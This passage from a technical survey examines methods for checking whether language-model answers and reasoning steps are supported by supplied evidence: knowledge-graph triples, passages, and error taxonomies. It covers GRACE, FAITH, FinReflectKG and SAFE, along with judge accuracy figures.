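A triple can easily lose a qualifier, such as a date. If the answer says "Reyes founded the company in 2012", the triple (Ana Reyes, founded, Norvik Labs) omits the year, and the claim passes even though no evidence mentions 2012. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Rykov and colleagues address it by adding details one at a time. Given evidence that a mushroom grows in China and an answer that says "northern China", their program tests "cultivated in China" and then "cultivated in northern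 China". Only the second fails, so "northern" is the unsupported word.

They used this method to label a new dataset automatically, then had two people check 100 examples. The automatic labels had an F1 of 0.867 for identifying the right sentences, but only 0.569 for the exact words. The two annotators themselves agreed only moderately on the exact words, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

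Extractors seldom invent triples outright. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that 2.4% of the 6,014 triples a language model extracted from research material were faulty. Most of the faulty triples were only loosely related to the text, while 0.65% of all triples had no basis in it and 0.27% distorted the meaning or direction of a relation. One of these distortions reversed cause and effect between media misrepresentation and legal barriers. The analysis does not cover claims that the model failed to extract.

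### Facts with more than two participants

A triple has room for two participants, but many facts have more. Suppose Reyes was chief executive of Norvik Labs from 2015 to 2019. Freebase handles such a fact by creating an intermediate node for the appointment and linking each part to it, roughly like this:

- (Norvik Labs, leadership, node 1)
- (node 1, person, Ana Reyes)
- (node 1, role, chief executive)
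- (node 1, from, 2015)
- (node 1, to, 2019)

The node has an identifier but no name. A program that turns each triple into its own sentence will produce something like "Node 1 from 2015", which entails nothing about Reyes. A retriever may also keep only some of the five triples. It is safer to gather all the triples around the node and write one sentence from them.

The extracted claims have the same difficulty. GraphEval instructs the model not to split related information into separate triples, because this could change its meaning, but also to put exactly three strings in each triple. The model can follow both instructions only by packing several parts into one string, such as "Norvik Labs from 2015 to 2019". If it drops the dates instead, an answer with the wrong dates will pass. The model must also discard any triple that doesn't make sense when read as a sentence, so the claim in it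 goes unchecked.

### Claims that need two triples

The claim that Reyes was born in Finland follows from two triples, so it fails the check if the checker receives only one of them. Giving the checker all five sentences works in the Norvik Labs example, but SubgraphRAG supplies a hundred triples. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, estimate that a triple takes about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a hundred take about 1,300. BERT, an older text model that many classifiers build on, accepts at most 512 tokens.

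When the evidence is too long, programs usually cut it into chunks, test the claim against each and keep the highest entailment score. If Reyes's birthplace is in one chunk and Turku's location is in another, neither chunk alone supports the claim. Grouping triples that share an entity would help, though a long path could still be split between chunks.

The checker may approve the claim anyway because it learned in training that Turku is in Finland. That gives the right verdict here, but a checker that relies on memory will also approve claims that are true but unsupported. Hu and colleagues found that Claude 2 often labelled unsupported triples as contradicted based on what it had memorized, and its F1 on unsupported triples was below 20%.

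### How the errors add up

An invented example shows what happens when extraction and entailment are each right 90% of the time. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 claims, of which 80 are supported and 20 are not:

- Of the 20 unsupported claims, the extractor misses one and drops the unsupported detail from another, which now looks supported. It extracts 18 correctly. The checker flags 90% of those 18 and 10% of the altered one, or 16.3 in total.
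- Of the 80 supported claims, the extractor misses four and distorts four so that the evidence no longer supports them. It extracts 72 correctly. The checker wrongly flags 10% of the 72 and rightly rejects 90% of the four distorted triples, which makes 10.8 false alarms.

The program therefore raises about 27 flags, and two in five are wrong. It reports a support rate of 71% when the true rate is 80%. False alarms become more common if the program flags an answer whenever any claim fails. Each supported claim has a 13.5% chance of being flagged, so an answer with five supported claims has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

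In Hu and colleagues' tests, entailment was the weaker stage. Human checks of 30 samples found that Claude 2 had extracted 94.5% of the claims and that 97.4% of its triples were faithful to the text. The best checker gave the right verdict on 81.3% of the human-labelled triples, and GPT-4 on 74.8%. These models are now old, but a more recent test also found some errors. Giordano and Razniewski gave their judge triples that a model had extracted from Wikipedia, along with passages retrieved from a collection that included the same articles. They report that the judge accepted 91.5%, so errors in extraction, retrieval and judging together account for the other 8.5%. When they replaced each object with one from a triple about another entity, the judge accepted only 2.2%. The judge is therefore good at detecting wrong objects, but the test didn't cover wrong or reversed relations.

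### Company filings with noisy triples

Language models extract many knowledge graphs from text, so the evidence may contain extraction errors. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested how these errors affect detectors. Its benchmark, FinBench-QA-Hallucination, contains 755 question-answer pairs about the 2024 annual reports of 57 large US companies. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, wrote each pair from a page of a report and five to seven uncorrected triples extracted from that page.

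Financial facts usually have several parts, and the graph stores the value, unit and period in one string, as in (Capital expenditures, Has_Value_Merged, 0.7bn-USD-FY-2024). This triple doesn't name the company, so a reader has to work it out from the page.

Nine AI researchers and engineers labelled the answers, one person per answer. An answer counted as grounded only if both the text and the triple the model cited supported it. If the triple contained a wrong value, the answer counted as a hallucination. By this standard, 513 answers were grounded and 242 were hallucinated.

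Kumar and colleagues ran each detector twice, once with the page alone and once with the page and the triples. The table gives F1 for grounded answers and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. The last column, reported for six of the detectors, counts the answers a detector classified correctly only with the triples and those it classified correctly only without them.

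| Detector | F1, text only | F1, with triples | MCC, text only | MCC, with triples | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 | 20 / 93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 | |
| Lynx-8B, a judge fine-tuned for this task | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 | 37 / 76 |
| Vectara hallucination classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 24 / 90 |
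| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 15 / 52 |
| DeBERTa-v3 entailment model | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 6 / 9 |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 22 / 31 |
| Stella embeddings | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 | |

With triples in the input, most of the detectors have an F1 score of about 0.809, which is what a detector would get by calling every answer grounded. MCC is therefore more informative than F1 here. The two large judges were the best detectors with text alone, and adding triples cut their MCC by 59% and 68%.

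Among the failures Kumar and colleagues examined, the most common cause was a triple with the wrong period. Other triples contained invented entities, wrong numbers or material from elsewhere on the page. The judges tended to accept a triple even when the text contradicted it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of errors from the effect of adding triples at all, because it had no condition with corrected triples and nobody measured how many triples were wrong.

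The embedding detectors lost only 9% and 13% of their MCC, perhaps because they are insensitive to the added material. They score an answer by its similarity to the closest line of the evidence, and the page already contains a close line for most answers. The entailment model recognised only 13 of the 242 hallucinations with text alone and 4 with triples. But it received each question and answer as one unit, so its result doesn't show how it would have done on separate claims.

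### Checking single claims against a graph

Upadhyay and colleagues gave the models a simpler task, judging one claim at a time with no extraction. They took 300 claims from FactKG, a set of about 108,000 claims written from DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia. Two models judged each claim, once from memory and once with every triple that included an entity in the claim. The triples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71.67% to 84.33% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.67% to 84.00%.

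The gains were largest for claims about whether an entity has some property at all. On claims that need a path of several triples, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.03% both times. The evidence included only triples within one link of the entities named in the claim, so the necessary triples may have been missing.

FactKG has only two labels, supported and refuted. With triples, GPT-4.1-mini judged 93.79% of the refuted claims correctly but only 69.92% of the supported ones. It may have called claims refuted when it found nothing to support them, a closed-world reading. The models cited about six triples per claim on average, but the researchers didn't check whether those triples entailed or contradicted the claim, so some correct verdicts could have come from the models' memory rather than from the triples.

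*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) continues the search beyond the first link. In each round, the system retrieves more triples, argues from the evidence both for and against the claim, and stops when one case is clearly stronger. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, it reached 88.12% accuracy on the full FactKG test set and 77.28% on claims that need several links. Removing the two-sided argument lowered accuracy by almost 25 points because the model then accepted too many claims. GPT-4.1-mini had leaned towards "refuted", so such checkers don't all lean the same way.

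### Scoring medical claims by their paths

Entailment models judge what sentences mean. FAITH, a medical fact-checker that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, introduced, scores the connection between a claim's two entities in a graph instead. GPT-4o extracts the claims as triples. The program then matches their entities to UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies with 3.4 million concepts and 23 million relations, and finds the shortest path between them. For a path of two links, the score is:

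score = S / (e^(100·PR) / u₁ + 1 / u₂)

S is the average cosine similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. PR is the PageRank of the entity in the middle, which is high for entities such as "disease" that can link almost any two others. u₁ and u₂ measure how closely each relation on the path is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. A longer path adds terms to the denominator and so usually lowers the score. The response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

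This method can give credit for claims that need two triples. For "Ana Reyes was born in Finland", it would find the path through Turku. But it would find a similar path for "the mayor of Turku is the mayor of Finland", because the formula doesn't check whether the two relations can be joined. For "Norvik Labs is based in Turku", the shortest path runs through the founder's birthplace, and the program never uses the triple about Oslo.

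Zhou and colleagues interpret negative scores as contradictions. Everything in the denominator is positive, so a score can be negative only if S is negative. They say a checker must distinguish relations such as "indication" and "contraindication", but embeddings often place opposites close together, so a contradiction may well get a positive score.

To compare FAITH with expert opinion, 20 UK clinicians each graded five responses to medical questions. There were at most 48 different responses, drawn from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and the official answers to 16 questions, and at least two clinicians graded each one. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' grades, the highest of the automatic measures tested. However, the clinicians consistently ranked the official answers first and Llama 3.1 last, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the three sources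 rather than an ability to tell good responses from bad ones within each source.

The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each response they had graded below full marks for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with an F1 of 0.62, and in 83.6% of cases the marked claim was among the five it scored lowest. The second figure is less impressive if the responses contain few claims.

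FAITH leaves out any claim whose entities it can't match to the graph, so a model could add any number of such claims without lowering its score. If Helsinki were missing from the graph, for example, the claim about Reyes's studies would be left out. The results also depend on the graph's quality. Agreement fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the nodes or added 20% false links.

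## GRACE: what kinds of unsupported steps models write and how well judges find them

A reasoning step can fail because the evidence doesn't support a fact in it or because its conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had annotators check for these problems separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three older language models. Annotators first decided whether each step introduced outside facts (an attribution step), drew an inference (a logic step) or did both. They then compared attribution steps with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia, and logic steps with the steps before them. They judged 87.5% of logic steps correct, but found that the paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of attribution steps. The low rate of support partly reflects the search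 for evidence, because the models answered from memory and a program looked for the paragraphs afterwards. Of 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined, 21 were true.

Pham and colleagues removed this uncertainty in GRACE by giving the models the evidence first. They told the models to base every step on the supplied passages, cite the ones they used and add nothing from elsewhere. An unfaithful step is one that introduces an unsupported or contradicted claim, so it breaks an explicit instruction.

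### From 160,000 traces to eight categories

The questions came from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, with irrelevant passages mixed in. ReClor and LogiQA contain multiple-choice questions from admissions and civil service exams, each about a short passage. Pham and colleagues dropped more than half of the exam questions, mainly because the answers depended on information outside the passage. Ten models answered the remaining 15,706 questions, producing about 160,000 traces and 640,000 steps. Eight of the models were open-weight, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

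GRACE derived its error categories from examples. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the ten models, read a sample of the traces and described in its own words what was wrong with each faulty step. A program turned the roughly 30,000 descriptions into embeddings and grouped similar ones, which gave 138 clusters and left 14% of the descriptions ungrouped. The researchers then merged clusters that shared a mechanism. For example, "Genealogical Relationship Confusion" and "Geographic and Entity Conflation" both went into a category called confusion. The largest cluster, with 10,700 descriptions, combined different errors of logic, so the researchers repeated the procedure on the errors from the exam questions. This gave four inference categories for the exam questions, in addition to the four grounding categories for the multi-hop questions.

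One model wrote all the descriptions, so the categories might have reflected that model's biases. Pham and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with Gemma-4-31B, and the new clusters fitted the same eight categories. This is reassuring, but people sorted the clusters by hand, and anyone who knew the original categories would have been inclined to find them again.

How errors were sorted also depended partly on the type of question. In the repeat run, steps that wrongly treated information as missing were labelled "evidence neglect" in multi-hop questions but "wrong argument reading" in exam questions. Pham and colleagues report that at least 97% of the errors in each question set were of one type, grounding or inference. Choices like this may have made the separation between question sets look cleaner than it is.

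### Four ways to misuse evidence

The table defines the grounding categories and gives an instance of each from the Norvik Labs triples.

| Category | What the step does | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | Makes a claim that nothing in the context supports | "Reyes studied in Helsinki" |
| Contradiction | Denies or conflicts with an explicit statement in the context | "Norvik Labs is not headquartered in Oslo" |
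| Confusion | Attaches information from the context to the wrong entity, or reverses a relation | "Berg advised Reyes" |
| Evidence neglect | Treats information as missing when it is present, or misses a change over time | "No triple gives Turku's country, so the answer is unknown" |

Groundedness violations include inventions, facts from memory and guesses. In one of GRACE's examples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote that the passages did not give the film director Mario Bava's place of death. It then chose Rome, because he had made an Italian film and the only Polish embassy in the passages was there. In an example of confusion, Llama-3.1-8B attributed the Dutch word for a type of college to Finland, although the passage also gave the Finnish word.

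These categories only partly match the verdicts "unsupported" and "contradicted". A groundedness violation is an unsupported claim, and a contradiction is a contradicted one. Confusion describes how an error arose, so the resulting claim can receive either verdict. For example, "Berg advised Reyes" is unsupported or contradicted depending on the constraints. Evidence neglect is a claim about the context itself, which a checker can test by searching the context.

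The categories also overlap. "Norvik Labs is based in Turku" conflicts with the triple about Oslo under the one-headquarters constraint, but Turku also appears in the triple about Reyes's birthplace, so the model may have mixed the two up. The claim could count as a contradiction or as confusion, but GRACE requires exactly one label. "Norvik Labs is based in Bergen" would be easier to classify because Bergen appears nowhere in the triples, which rules out confusion.

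*Do LLMs Understand Context?* avoids some of this ambiguity by comparing a model's triples with reference triples one part at a time. Besides relation mismatches, it counts entity mismatches, extra triples and missing triples. An extra triple is roughly a groundedness violation. A missing triple has no equivalent in GRACE, whose annotators labelled only the steps a model wrote, so a trace can skip a necessary step and every remaining step can still be faithful. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) addresses such omissions by measuring whether a model recalls and applies the facts a problem requires.

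The inference categories concern what a step concludes from the passage:

- **Reversed reasoning** swaps a condition and its consequence. Everyone born in Turku was born in Finland, but it doesn't follow that everyone born in Finland was born in Turku.
- **Wrong argument reading** mistakes what a passage argues, for example by treating a premise as the conclusion.
- **Rule violation** ignores a stated constraint. One model sent a traveller to Canada although the passage ruled that out.
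- **Overreaching claim** concludes too much, such as turning "almost all" into "every".

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, make a similar division in their survey, which lists groundedness and validity as separate criteria.

### How often the steps were unfaithful

Three judges, two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model, labelled every step in the 160,000 traces. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful in 79.2% of cases. Pham and colleagues took their training data mostly from traces on which the judges agreed, and their test data from traces on which the judges disagreed. The test set contains 437 traces with 2,044 steps. Two people independently labelled each step and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the category of error. A third person settled any differences.

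The annotators judged 44.0% of the steps unfaithful on MuSiQue and 49.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 29.4% on LogiQA and 30.8% on ReClor. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors on the multi-hop questions.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the traces were chosen for being disputed, and when judges agree about a trace, it is often because the trace has no errors. Choosing disputed traces may also have changed the mix of errors. In the larger sample that produced the categories, confusion accounted for 47.2% of grounding errors and groundedness violations for 39.5%. When Gemma-4-31B described the same steps, the figures were 44.2% and 42.5%. That sample isn't typical either, because it included every trace with a wrong answer but only 2,000 traces with right answers from each model. The two categories seem to be about equally common, and both are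 far more common than the other two.

High rates also appear without this selection. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 181 steps from 82 similar questions and found that 59% lacked adequate evidence. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was small and answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It also had to search for its own evidence, so some steps failed because of a poor search.

The rate of unfaithful steps depends heavily on the model. In GRACE's test set, it averaged 23.8% for open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion parameters and 43.7% for those with 7 to 14 billion. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest rate, 16.1%, and GPT-4o-mini the highest, 58.1%. The overall rate would therefore have been different with other models, and newer ones may well do better.

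Supplying the right evidence does not prevent errors, at least in small models. *SupportChain* (2026) reports that its system had all the necessary passages for most of the questions it got wrong on two multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. In one case, the model picked the wrong leader from a passage about a meeting on a different date, then based the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. GRACE's annotators would probably label the initial mistake "confusion".

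### Right answers after unfaithful steps

Of the traces with an unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (51.6% on the multi-hop questions and 47.3% on the exam questions). Nguyen and colleagues had already found a gap between right answers and accepted reasoning on graph questions in 2024, but they used a program's matches to judge the reasoning. GRACE uses human labels instead.

Two of GRACE's examples show how this happens. In the first, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. According to one passage, he began his career at IF Brommapojkarna, and according to another, a coach left this club for its "Stockholm rival". The model wrote that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The annotators marked this step as unfaithful because the fact about Bromma came from the model's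 memory. But "Stockholm rival" alone comes close to supporting the conclusion, and the annotators accepted a later step that described the club as based in Stockholm, so the unsupported fact may have been unnecessary.

In the second example, Qwen3-8B had to find the flaw in an argument that a man had committed fraud by selling a bicycle with defective brakes. The model accepted the argument in its first step, but wrote in the next that fraud required him to know about the defect. It chose the right option, and that answer didn't depend on the faulty first step.

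Such recoveries also occur in mathematics and science. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined faulty steps that the final answer did not rely on. In 40.0% of these cases the model had switched to another strategy, and in 33.3% it had explicitly corrected the mistake. GRACE's result doesn't seem to be explained by multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right option despite a faulty step, since the share was slightly lower on those questions than on the others.

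The 49.5% therefore combines reliance on memory, mistakes that the model later corrected, and extra claims that the answer didn't need. Reliance on memory is the most worrying for anyone who wants answers based on the supplied evidence, because it will produce wrong answers when the model's memory is wrong. The share may also be lower in ordinary traces, because judges are more likely to disagree about subtle errors, which are less likely to make an answer wrong.

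The figure also does not mean that half of all right answers contain an unfaithful step, because that share depends partly on how many right answers came from fully faithful traces.

### How well judges find the errors

Pham and colleagues then tested how well language models could reproduce the annotators' labels. Each model, acting as a judge, received the context, the question, the full trace and definitions of the four relevant categories. It labelled every step as faithful or unfaithful and gave each unfaithful step a category and an explanation. The detection score is an F1 for classifying steps as faithful or unfaithful. The category score is the F1 averaged over the four categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

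The table's first two score columns are averages over all four question sets. The last two are averages over the two multi-hop sets, which are closest to questions about knowledge graphs.

| Judge | Detection | Category | Detection, multi-hop | Category, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.46 | 72.08 | 79.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.53 | 58.43 | 81.5 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.46 | 58.50 | 77.3 | 58.9 |
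| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.70 | 47.15 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.19 | 63.36 | 75.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.59 | 54.36 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.85 | 41.57 | 71.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.60 | 35.17 | 61.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.56 | 27.21 | 59.2 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.76 | 26.88 | 54.2 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 71.21 | 61.23 | 77.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68.57 | 64.76 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
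| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 66.04 | 58.03 | 77.4 | 66.1 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best overall scores, although GPT-5.4 was slightly better at detecting errors on the multi-hop questions. Stronger models have been released since, so these scores don't show what the best current judges can do.

The judges' low scores look worse when compared with a checker that flags every step. Such a checker finds every error, and its precision equals the share of steps that are unfaithful, w, so its F1 is 2w / (1 + w). Ji and colleagues give this formula for a similar score, which counts whether a checker flags anything in the trace of a wrongly answered question. Two of their checkers reached 91.4 on that score by flagging about 95% of steps, although they distinguished good steps from bad ones no better than chance. If GRACE's detection score is the F1 for unfaithful steps, as is usual for error detection,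 flagging everything would score about 55 overall and 63 on the multi-hop questions. Qwen3-14B barely beats the overall figure, and the three smallest judges without fine-tuning all fall below the multi-hop figure.

The selection of the test set probably also put some judges at a disadvantage. Disagreements among three judges determined the test set, and two of those judges, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are also in the table. When the three disagree about whether a step is faithful, at least one of them is wrong, so the test set contains unusually many of their mistakes. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 were not used in the selection, so their lead might be smaller on ordinary traces.

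Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers re-examined QAGS-C and SummEval, two of the sets used to test GraphEval. When a model gave its reasons and marked the relevant words, the reviewers often sided with it over the original labels. A persuasive explanation can also mislead a reviewer, so this doesn't prove that the models were right. GRACE used two annotators and an adjudicator, which should have caught many labeling errors, but the best judges may still be somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest.

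Showing the judges the error categories helped them detect errors. Gemma-4-31B's detection score rose from 68.8 to 77.5, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 68.7 to 74.6. Most of Qwen3.5-27B's gain came from the exam questions, and its score on the multi-hop questions rose only from 72.1 to 74.7. The categories may remind a judge what to look for, but they also show what the annotators had learned to count as an error. Some of the gain may therefore reflect closer agreement with GRACE's conventions and might not carry over to another set of labels.

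When the judges assessed one step at a time, seeing the earlier steps but not the later ones, Gemma-4-31B's detection score fell from 77.5 to 67.3, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 74.6 to 75.6. A system that checks steps as the model writes them has to work this way, so its designers can't assume a judge will do as well as it did on complete traces.

Fine-tuning made small judges much better. Pham and colleagues trained three small models on 6,915 traces labelled by the automatic judges. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's detection score from 45.76 to 66.04 and Qwen3-8B's from 49.56 to 71.21. On the multi-hop questions, both fine-tuned models matched Gemma-4-31B at detection and beat GPT-5.4 at naming the category. They did less well on the exam questions, where judging a step often means following an argument. Pham and colleagues also used a small fine-tuned judge as a reward in training other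 models.

REVEAL found the same contrast when it tested an entailment model based on T5, an older text model. The entailment model was the best of six checkers at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step, with a macro-F1 of 88.4. At deciding whether a step followed from the previous ones, it scored 47.3, the lowest of the five checkers that attempted this.

### From passages to triples

GRACE uses only prose as evidence, and Pham and colleagues call knowledge graphs a natural extension. Some of its categories should apply to triples with little change, while others depend on features of prose.

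Groundedness violations should also occur in reasoning over knowledge graphs, and they may be more common there. An article about Ana Reyes would probably mention that Turku, her birthplace, is in Finland, but a retriever could easily return the birthplace without the country, leaving the model to fill the gap from memory. What counts as a violation would also depend on which rules for joining facts one accepts, whereas GRACE's annotators could rely on an ordinary reading of English. Borderline cases are likely to be common. In REVEAL, 13 of the 21 true but unsupported steps had relevant evidence, but confirming them took further reasoning or knowledge, such as what the initials "ACM" stand for.

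Contradictions would be harder to establish from triples. In one of GRACE's examples, a model said the Russians had won a battle although the passage stated that "the French had won". Triples rarely rule out a claim so directly. Without the one-headquarters constraint, for example, annotators would have to call the claim about Bergen a groundedness violation.

Confusion could become more or less common when models reason over triples instead of text. GRACE's multi-hop contexts had a median length of 1,562 words, long enough for a model to mix up people and places. A triple names both of its entities, so there are no pronouns to misread, but its meaning depends on their order. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tested whether five small models could tell a relation from its inverse in a sentence. On one set of sentences, Llama-3.1-8B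 had a macro-F1 of 67.28 when asked about the relation in one direction and 24.71 in the other.

The benchmark may have some relations backwards. In one example, the expected relation from the physicist Aage Bohr to his father, Niels, is "child". But under the Wikidata description included in some prompts, "child" means that the object is the subject's child, so the right answer would be "father". Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be correct answers. Anyone labelling confusion in triples would first have to decide in which direction to read each relation.

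Simple cases of evidence neglect would be easy to detect, because a program can search the list for a triple that the model described as missing. A step such as "No triple gives Reyes's country of birth" is harder to judge, because it is literally true but two of the triples together supply the answer. It can also be hard to decide whether a model was right to answer "unknown". *KG-Guard* (2026), a detector that labels the entities in a retrieved graph, can't assess such answers because "unknown" is not an entity in the graph. The part of the category about changes over time would apply only to triples with dates.

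Among the inference categories, wrong argument reading hardly applies to a list of facts. Reversed reasoning and rule violations would matter if the prompt included rules or constraints. Overreaching claims could be a serious problem, because retrieved triples are usually incomplete. Incomplete triples can't support "Reyes founded only one company", for example, even if they mention no other company. They also can't settle many questions that ask for a total or for the largest or earliest of something.

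2WikiMultiHopQA would be a good dataset for testing these predictions because its questions draw on both Wikidata triples and Wikipedia articles. Researchers could give the same models the triples instead of the passages and compare the errors question by question.

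## Checking each step before the model takes the next: SAFE and Verify-on-Graph

GRACE's judges label a trace after the model has finished it, when an early mistake may already have caused errors in several later steps. A system can instead check each step as the model writes it and send back the bad ones. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) does this with a verifier trained to check steps and suggest corrections, on questions that come with Wikipedia passages. Verify-on-Graph, or *VoG* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works directly on a knowledge graph. It checks a search plan against the triples it retrieves and revises the plan when the two conflict.

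### One fact per step

SAFE (Stepwise Atomic Feedback for Error correction) requires each step to correspond to one valid triple, every entity to be grounded in the supplied context, and every relation to be explainable and independently checkable. The step "Ana Reyes, who was born in Turku, founded Norvik Labs" breaks the first rule because it states two facts. With one triple per step, a checker never has to decide what to do with a step that is only half supported.

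If applied literally, the rule would also ban legitimate reasoning. In one question, the model must work out which of two films has the older director. The passages give each director's date of birth, but no triple states who is older. Kwon and colleagues' prompts therefore distinguish attribution steps from logical steps. An attribution step takes one explicit fact from one passage and cites it. A logical step makes one comparison, calculation or inference from earlier steps and may not bring in anything new. A third kind of step only submits the answer. REVEAL similarly separated attribution from logic but let a step do both.

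The one-triple rule applies only to attribution steps. The model can make a claim that joins facts if it writes out those facts first. But SAFE's verifier has no list of accepted rules for joining facts. It is prompted only to check whether the inference is logically valid, so it has to work out that facts about birthplaces can be joined with facts about locations, but facts about mayors can't.

The prompts also make exceptions to the rule for some attribution steps. When planning for HotpotQA, the model must treat finding "the 2011 film scored by Chris Bacon that is based on Shakespeare" as a single step, although it involves at least three facts. *Graph of Verification* (2025) is more flexible. It checks individual steps in well-structured tasks and larger blocks when the reasoning is in ordinary language. Larger blocks allow steps that combine facts, but they make it harder to identify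 which claim failed.

### Questions that the evidence can't answer

Before training the verifier, Kwon and colleagues checked whether the questions could be verified. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to turn the passages containing each question's evidence into triples. They prompted it to replace every pronoun with a full name, which avoids the "she" problem in the Norvik trace. The model then reread the passages up to twice for missed facts and merged different names for the same entity, such as "USA" and "United States". Finally, it searched the triples for a path from the entities in the question to the official answer. If it found none, the program flagged the question as unverifiable.

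| Dataset | Flagged training questions | Flagged validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 7,452 of 167,454 (4.5%) | 901 of 12,576 (7.2%) |
| HotpotQA | 2,376 of 90,447 (2.6%) | 227 of 7,345 (3.1%) |
| MuSiQue | 2,149 of 19,902 (10.8%) | 342 of 2,412 (14.2%) |

The researchers inspected 150 flagged questions and found that only 2% were sound. Of the flawed ones, 77% lacked the evidence needed to answer them. For example, one question asks where the composer Erich Wolfgang Korngold died, but the passages give only the year. Another asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passages call her Palestinian, but the official answer is "Lebanon". A third asks about Lauren Bacall's spouse, but the passages mention only that she and Humphrey Bogart starred in a radio series together.

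A model can get such questions right only by guessing or using its memory, so these datasets reward unsupported steps. GRACE took questions from two of them, so some of its groundedness violations may have been the only way to reach the expected answer. But the inspection covered only flagged questions, so we don't know how many flawed ones went unflagged. A path through the triples can exist without justifying the answer, as the river-basin link between Bolivia and Brazil showed.

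### Training on corrupted steps

The verifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-120B generated its training data by writing correct traces for questions that had passed the check, then replacing individual steps with errors of a specified type. The researchers therefore knew the location and type of each error without human labeling. The verifier learned to return an error type, a diagnosis and guidance on what to write next.

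SAFE has ten error types, which the verifier checks in a fixed order:

| What the verifier checks | Error types |
|---|---|
| The final answer | *wrong conclusion*: it doesn't match the preceding steps |
| Whether any other step is useful | *overthinking*: the answer is already available; *off-topic*: the step doesn't help; *redundancy*: it repeats an earlier step; *inefficiency*: it does nothing, such as announcing a plan |
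| Whether an attribution step is grounded | *contradictory*: it conflicts with a passage; *unsupported*: the fact is absent; *information miss*: it overlooks a fact that is present; *premature attribution*: it describes an entity before linking it to the question |
| Whether a logical step is valid | *logical fallacy*: the conclusion doesn't follow |

Three of the grounding errors resemble categories in GRACE, but SAFE has no "confusion" category. In one example, a model placed Lake Eden in New York because a passage mentioned a place there called Eden, although another passage put the lake in Alberta. SAFE's verifier labeled this step contradictory, whereas GRACE's annotators would probably have labeled it confusion.

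The verifier checks whether a step is useful before checking whether it is true, and it stops at the first error, so it labels an invented fact that doesn't help answer the question as off-topic. Kwon and colleagues report that 64.1% of the errors their verifier detected were about usefulness, and they conclude that the structure of models' reasoning is a bigger problem than missing knowledge. The order of the checks must account for part of that figure, but nobody knows how many of the useless steps were also false.

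Deliberately inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The teacher model adds a step that fits the definition of an error type to an otherwise correct trace, while a real trace may contain several related, plausible mistakes. Kwon and colleagues tried to correct for this by training a first verifier and looking for its recurring weaknesses, such as confusing similar names and mishandling numerical comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B then wrote corrected feedback for 848 of these hard cases, which brought the training set to 11,515 examples.

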